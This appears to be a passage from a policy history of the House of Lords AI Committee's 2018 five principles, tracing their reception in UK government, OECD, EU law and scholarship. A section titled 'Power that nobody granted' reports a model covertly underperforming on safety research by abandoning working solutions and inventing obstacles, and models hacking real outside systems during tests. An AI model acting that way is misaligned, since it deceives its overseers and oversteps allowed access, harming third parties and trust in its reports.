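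The fifth principle applies only when AI is given autonomous power, so it does not cover someone who uses AI as a tool to fake a video of a politician. It would cover software that chose its own victims and wrote each of them a fraudulent email. The Committee mentioned the automation of such emails as a danger, but much of the deception that worried it falls outside the principle.

The 2018 report opens with a story about an ordinary day in a world full of AI. The main character rings the bank about suspicious activity on an account, and someone called Sarah helps to order a replacement card. The caller then realises that Sarah is software that sounds just like a person. This is slightly unnerving, but Sarah dealt with the request and the caller does "not particularly mind".

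On a plain reading, the principle forbids Sarah. The software handles the call by itself, and its human name and voice mislead the caller into thinking it is a person. The lack of harm is no defence, because the Committee listed deceiving separately from hurting. Somebody at the bank chose the name and the voice, which weakens any reply that Sarah never claimed to be human or that the bank only wanted to answer calls quickly.

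The Committee probably did not intend this result. It told the story without criticising the bank, and it asked companies only to set up a voluntary way of telling consumers when AI makes "significant or sensitive" decisions about them. Replacing a bank card is unlikely to count as one. The Committee may therefore have meant something narrower by "deceive", such as tricking people against their interests, but it did not say so.

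The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, addresses the same problem with two rules. Article 5 bans AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if they materially distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and cause or are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The ban would not cover Sarah, since the caller wanted a card and got one. Article 50 requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Sarah would break this rule, but the bank could comply by adding a sentence at the start of the call to say that she is an AI.

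The EU's approach is easier to apply because it doesn't treat a chatty bank assistant and a harmful fraud as the same offence. Its overlap with the fifth principle is not evidence that the EU borrowed from the Committee. The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes, so it doesn't apply to Harpy.

### Power that nobody granted

Sarah's bank decided to use Sarah, so "vested" fits that case better than one in which an AI system does something nobody asked for. OpenAI (November 2026), in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, reported that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without saying so. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. That looks like deceiving human beings, but nobody at OpenAI had vested a power to deceive in the model.

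*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes a less clear-cut case, in which Anthropic's models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Staff had assigned the models hacking tasks and told them they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, but judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. The Committee wrote the principle for narrow systems and regarded superintelligence as remote, so it had little reason to plan for either case.

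The best reply is that the principle governs what people delegate. A code of conduct binds the organisations that sign it, and a machine cannot sign one. On this view, a company should work out what a system could do to people without supervision before deploying it, and then limit the system's access or keep a person in charge. A company that skips this step has in effect vested the power in the system, whether or not it meant to. This reading makes sense of the word "vested" and would cover a carelessly connected hacking test.

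The fifth principle doesn't cover a company that takes every reasonable precaution and still ends up with a model that misleads its staff, because that company has delegated nothing improper and so has kept to the principle. To cover such cases, the code would have needed a further duty to test systems for deception, monitor them in use and withdraw them when they deceive people. The Committee's proposed checklists could have included this duty, but the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation would have had to write it.

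## The government's answer and the principles' later influence

The government neither accepted nor rejected the AI code. Its June 2018 response answered the two recommendations about ethical codes in two short paragraphs, neither of which mentions a code. In the first, the government observed that "high level themes" were emerging around the ethical use of data and AI, and that many were "not inherently new or unique". In the second, it promised that the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation would identify ways to improve how people use the technology, after a public consultation. The government repeated both paragraphs a few pages later in its answer to all nine recommendations that involved the Centre. Ministers were still setting up the Centre, and admitted that they had "answered in part or omitted" those recommendations.

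The government did not reply directly to the five principles and was not obliged to, because paragraph 417, which lists them, was not one of the numbered recommendations. Ministers therefore never had to say whether they agreed that AI should have no autonomous power to deceive people. The Committee could have required an answer by including the principles in recommendation 74.

Recommendation 72 formally proposed a global summit, but it fared no better. The government's two-paragraph reply described its new AI institutions and a support package worth up to £0.95 billion, and did not mention a summit. In their covering letter, Gyimah and James (2018), the two ministers responsible, said they were "sympathetic to the ambition of the report" and promised to keep considering it.

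Lord Clement-Jones called the result "a mixed scorecard" when the Lords debated it on 19 November 2018. According to Hansard, he credited ministers with accepting that public trust required an ethical approach and with starting work on the Centre, but criticised them on health, education and autonomous weapons. He did not list the code among either the successes or the failures. He complained that ethical AI was getting "a great deal of lip service", and asked whether the Centre would "deliver a national ethical framework".

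### What became of the code

The Centre never produced the AI code. Within three months of the debate, its chair, Roger Taylor, told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee that others had already done a lot of work on principles and that the Centre would instead ask what those principles meant in practice (*Work of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation*, 2019). It planned two reviews, one of bias in algorithms and one of online targeting.

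Taylor's evidence also suggests that the Centre could not have run the scheme the Lords wanted. The Committee's seal of approval depended on public awareness, and Taylor thought it "over-optimistic" to expect the Centre's £2.5 million for the year to make much difference to that. The Centre could also only advise. When an MP asked what powers he had if a government department refused to cooperate, Taylor replied "None", apart from saying publicly that it had refused.

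The Committee's ideas had support inside the Centre, whose board included Croft, a member of the Committee, and Kriti Sharma of Sage, a witness to the inquiry. But by February 2020 Croft was recommending a different list. Church in Parliament's *Bishop of Oxford calls for agreed principles* (2020) reproduces a speech in which he recalled the Committee's "five clear principles" and then told the Lords that the Centre had "informally adopted" those of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich democracies. The UK had signed up to the OECD principles in May 2019, and Croft wanted them to be the reference point "in every piece of work".

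The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government Response to the Committee on Standards in Public Life* refers to three sets of principles for AI in the public sector, none of which is the Lords' five. They are the OECD's principles, the Alan Turing Institute's FAST SUM principles, and the government's own Data Ethics Framework.

The House of Lords Liaison Committee checked on progress in October 2020 (*Artificial Intelligence Committee*, 2020). Carly Kind, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches data and AI, told peers that 100 ethical codes and guidelines had appeared since their first inquiry began. The 2018 Committee had wanted a shared code to prevent such proliferation. Kind thought there was now general agreement on principles, but that self-regulation had failed to secure accountability or public trust. Taylor described the Centre's work at the same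 session without mentioning a code. Later that morning, Lord Hollick asked ministers whether an ethical framework should have a statutory footing. Caroline Dinenage, the digital minister, said existing legal mechanisms were "sufficient for now".

By December the Lords had stopped asking for a code. In their follow-up report, *No Room for Complacency*, they asked the Centre to publish national standards instead. According to UK Parliament's *No room for government complacency on artificial intelligence, says new Lords report* (2020), these would consist of one framework for developing AI ethically and another for using it. *UK House of Lords AI Report*, a summary by the law firm Allen & Overy, says the Lords were concerned in the follow-up report that self-regulation risked "a lack of uniformity and enforceability". Mike Lynch had made a similar objection to the voluntary code three years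 earlier. But the Lords still opposed a single regulatory regime for all AI, so it isn't clear who would have enforced the new standards.

Ministers did not take up this request either. In the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government Response to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2021), they pointed to existing guidance for the public sector and said they were still considering what the Centre should do in future. The three functions they planned for it did not include writing standards: monitoring AI, working with partners, and testing possible interventions. The Lords had also asked for a Cabinet committee to direct AI policy, but ministers said only that they would consider this in a future national strategy.

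When peers debated the follow-up report in May 2022, they also indicated that Croft had thought of the principles before the Committee did. According to Hansard (2022), Clement-Jones credited Croft with "coming up with the idea in the first place". Croft said there had originally been ten commandments, which the Committee "wisely whittled down". Both were recalling events from four years earlier, but their accounts agree with each other and with the date of Croft's seminar talk.

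Croft reviewed each of the five principles and conceded that they were "not perfect, in hindsight". He judged the government weakest on education, and used the fifth principle to call for a United Nations treaty limiting killer robots. Clement-Jones wanted rules across government and business "to embed the OECD principles", and no longer argued for the Lords' list.

The minister, Lord Parkinson, reported that the Centre had been helping to write ethical principles for defence and self-driving vehicles. These were in effect sector-specific versions of the code, although the code itself did not exist.

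In February 2024 the government renamed the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation as the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit (2024), dropping "ethics" from the name. A minister later said, in Parallel Parliament's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and Responsible Technology Adoption Unit* (2025), that its remit had not changed. By then the unit no longer existed separately, because the government had moved its work into the Government Digital Service and a new AI Opportunities Unit in January 2025, according to the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* (2025).

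### The 2023 white paper

In March 2023, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published five cross-sector principles for AI in *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, a white paper (a formal statement of government policy). Existing regulators were to apply the principles within their own sectors, at first without a new legal duty to do so.

The Committee, the white paper and the OECD each list five principles, but the matching number is a coincidence. The table sets the three lists side by side, and a dash means that a list has no separate principle on the subject.

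| Subject | The Committee (2018) | OECD (2019) | White paper (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit | Common good and benefit of humanity | Benefit to people and the planet | – |
| Understanding | Intelligibility | Transparency | Appropriate transparency and explainability |
| Fairness | Fairness | Part of the principle on human rights and democratic values | Fairness |
| Data | No diminishing of data rights or privacy | Privacy, as part of the same principle | –, though fairness includes respect for legal rights |
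| Education | A right for all citizens | – | – |
| Harm | No autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive | Robustness, security and safety | Safety, security and robustness |
| Responsibility | – | Accountability | Accountability and governance |
| Challenge | – | Part of transparency | Contestability and redress |

Only intelligibility and fairness from the Lords' list were still recognisable in the white paper, which weakened intelligibility by adding the word "appropriate". The government dropped education and the common good as principles, although it pursued skills and economic benefits through other policies. It replaced the ban on autonomous power by asking people to identify and manage risks throughout a system's life. This is much easier for a regulator to apply because it leaves room for judgement. It also permits systems the Committee's wording would have ruled out, such as one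 that could hurt people but whose operators had assessed the risk and judged it tolerable.

The two additions fill a gap in the Lords' five principles, which do not cover who is answerable for a decision or how a patient or loan applicant could contest it. The Committee discussed both subjects elsewhere in its report but left them out of the list.

The white paper's link to the OECD is documented, since the department wrote that its principles built on the OECD's and reflected the UK's commitment to them. The wording also supports the link. The white paper calls for systems to work in a "robust, secure and safe way", a phrase that also appears in Croft's 2020 summary of the OECD's list, according to Church in Parliament. The link to the Lords' five principles is only a resemblance. In the 2022 debate, Parkinson said the government was considering "cross-cutting principles" and that the Lords'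 reports would continue to shape its thinking. That is a participant's claim of influence, but ministers make similar statements at the end of most Lords debates.

The 2018 report had a clearer influence on the white paper's system of enforcement. The UK Government replied that year that it "agrees with the recommendation" to leave AI to existing regulators. Ministers cited the Lords' view again in the *National AI Strategy* of 2021, and the white paper kept the same approach. But the government was already inclined that way, and later advisers gave it similar advice. Lord Evans, who chaired the Committee on Standards in Public Life, told peers in 2022 that his committee had also preferred to rely on sector regulators. So although the government's agreement is documented, the Lords report may not have changed anyone's mind.

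The Lords' principles resemble the OECD's, but there is also no clear evidence that they influenced the white paper indirectly through the OECD. The dates allow it, since the OECD's experts did most of their drafting in the year after the 2018 report. Clement-Jones described the Committee in 2022 as "early advocates for international agreement on the principles", but that does not mean it supplied the text. The OECD's formal recommendation refers to human rights instruments, the UN's development goals and the OECD's own earlier standards, and does not mention the Lords. The subjects that the two lists share were already common in AI ethics by 2018.

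### The principles in the academic literature

Scholars used the list more directly than ministers did. Luciano Floridi, an Oxford philosopher, led a group that published *AI4People* (2018), a proposed ethical framework for AI in Europe. The group compared six existing sets of principles containing 47 principles in total, including the Lords' five from paragraph 417. It sorted these under four headings used in medical ethics: beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm), autonomy and justice. It added a fifth heading, "explicability", for principles that did not fit the other four.

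Floridi and Josh Cowls set out the same synthesis in *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society* (2019). They placed the Lords' common good under beneficence and made intelligibility half of explicability, with accountability as the other half. They discussed the fifth principle, a ban on hurting and destroying, under autonomy, although it seems to belong under non-maleficence. They treated it as a narrower version of the idea that people should choose which decisions to hand over to machines.

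Treating the principle as a rule about delegation fits the word "vested", but it removes the absolute ban. Under the combined principle of autonomy, people may delegate a decision as long as they can take it back. An air defence system with a working override could satisfy that rule, but it would still violate the Lords' wording if someone had given it autonomous power to kill.

Both papers name the Lords' list as a source, but its influence on what came afterwards is harder to establish. Floridi also served on the European Commission's expert group on AI, whose 2019 guidelines made explicability one of four ethical principles. This is probably the most plausible route from paragraph 417 to policy outside the UK. However, the Lords contributed about a tenth of the material the framework drew on, and most of that overlapped with the other five lists, so the framework might have been the same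 without them. Floridi was on the Centre's board too, according to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee. The Centre therefore had both an author of the original list and an author of its best-known synthesis, but it still adopted the OECD's principles.

*The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (2019), by Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena, reviewed 84 documents from around the world, including the Lords' 2018 report, and grouped their contents under eleven ethical values. Transparency was the most common, appearing in 73 documents, and no value appeared in all 84. The study gave the Lords' report the same weight as a company's web page of principles. The study is good evidence that the Committee's concerns were widely shared, but it cannot show who borrowed from whom and was not intended to.

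### From Bletchley to Burnham

The UK held its global AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, four years after the Committee's deadline. The Committee had wanted governments, industry, academics and civil society to meet "on as equal a footing as possible" and develop a common ethical framework. Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, focused instead on the dangers of the most advanced models. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed a declaration that recognised those risks and promised cooperation. Sunak then held a public conversation with Elon Musk, from whose school of thought Clement-Jones had distanced himself five years earlier. The summit's only link to the Committee's proposal is a resemblance, and its subject was closer to the worries about superintelligence that the Committee had set aside than to data and automated decisions.

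Two members of the Committee have since tried to legislate. One of them, Lord Holmes of Richmond, reintroduced his Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill in March 2025. It would create an AI Authority and require it to have regard to the white paper's five principles, which the bill repeats almost word for word. Holmes had helped to write the Lords' list, but he may have chosen the white paper's because he thought ministers would find it harder to reject their own principles.

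Clement-Jones introduced a narrower bill in September 2024, which was still before Parliament in 2025. It would make public authorities assess the impact of an algorithm before using it to make or support decisions about people. In 2020 Kind had praised a similar Canadian duty in evidence to the House of Lords Liaison Committee, where Clement-Jones asked the questions. Both bills have documented links to people involved in the earlier work, but neither would enact the five principles. Both are private members' bills, which rarely become law without the government's support.

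The closest recent parallel to the fifth principle is *We need to draw a line in the sand*, published by the UK Prime Minister's Office on 30 November 2026. In it, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He plans to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. He will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI, which ministers had declined to promise the Lords nearly six years earlier.

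These are only resemblances. Burnham was warning that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, which the Committee had not planned for, and human control is such a common demand that he need not have taken it from paragraph 417. His wording also differs in substance, because a system under full human control could still deceive people on instruction, and one outside anyone's control could hurt nobody.

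Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill, according to *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, December 2026). The Committee had wanted the British code first.
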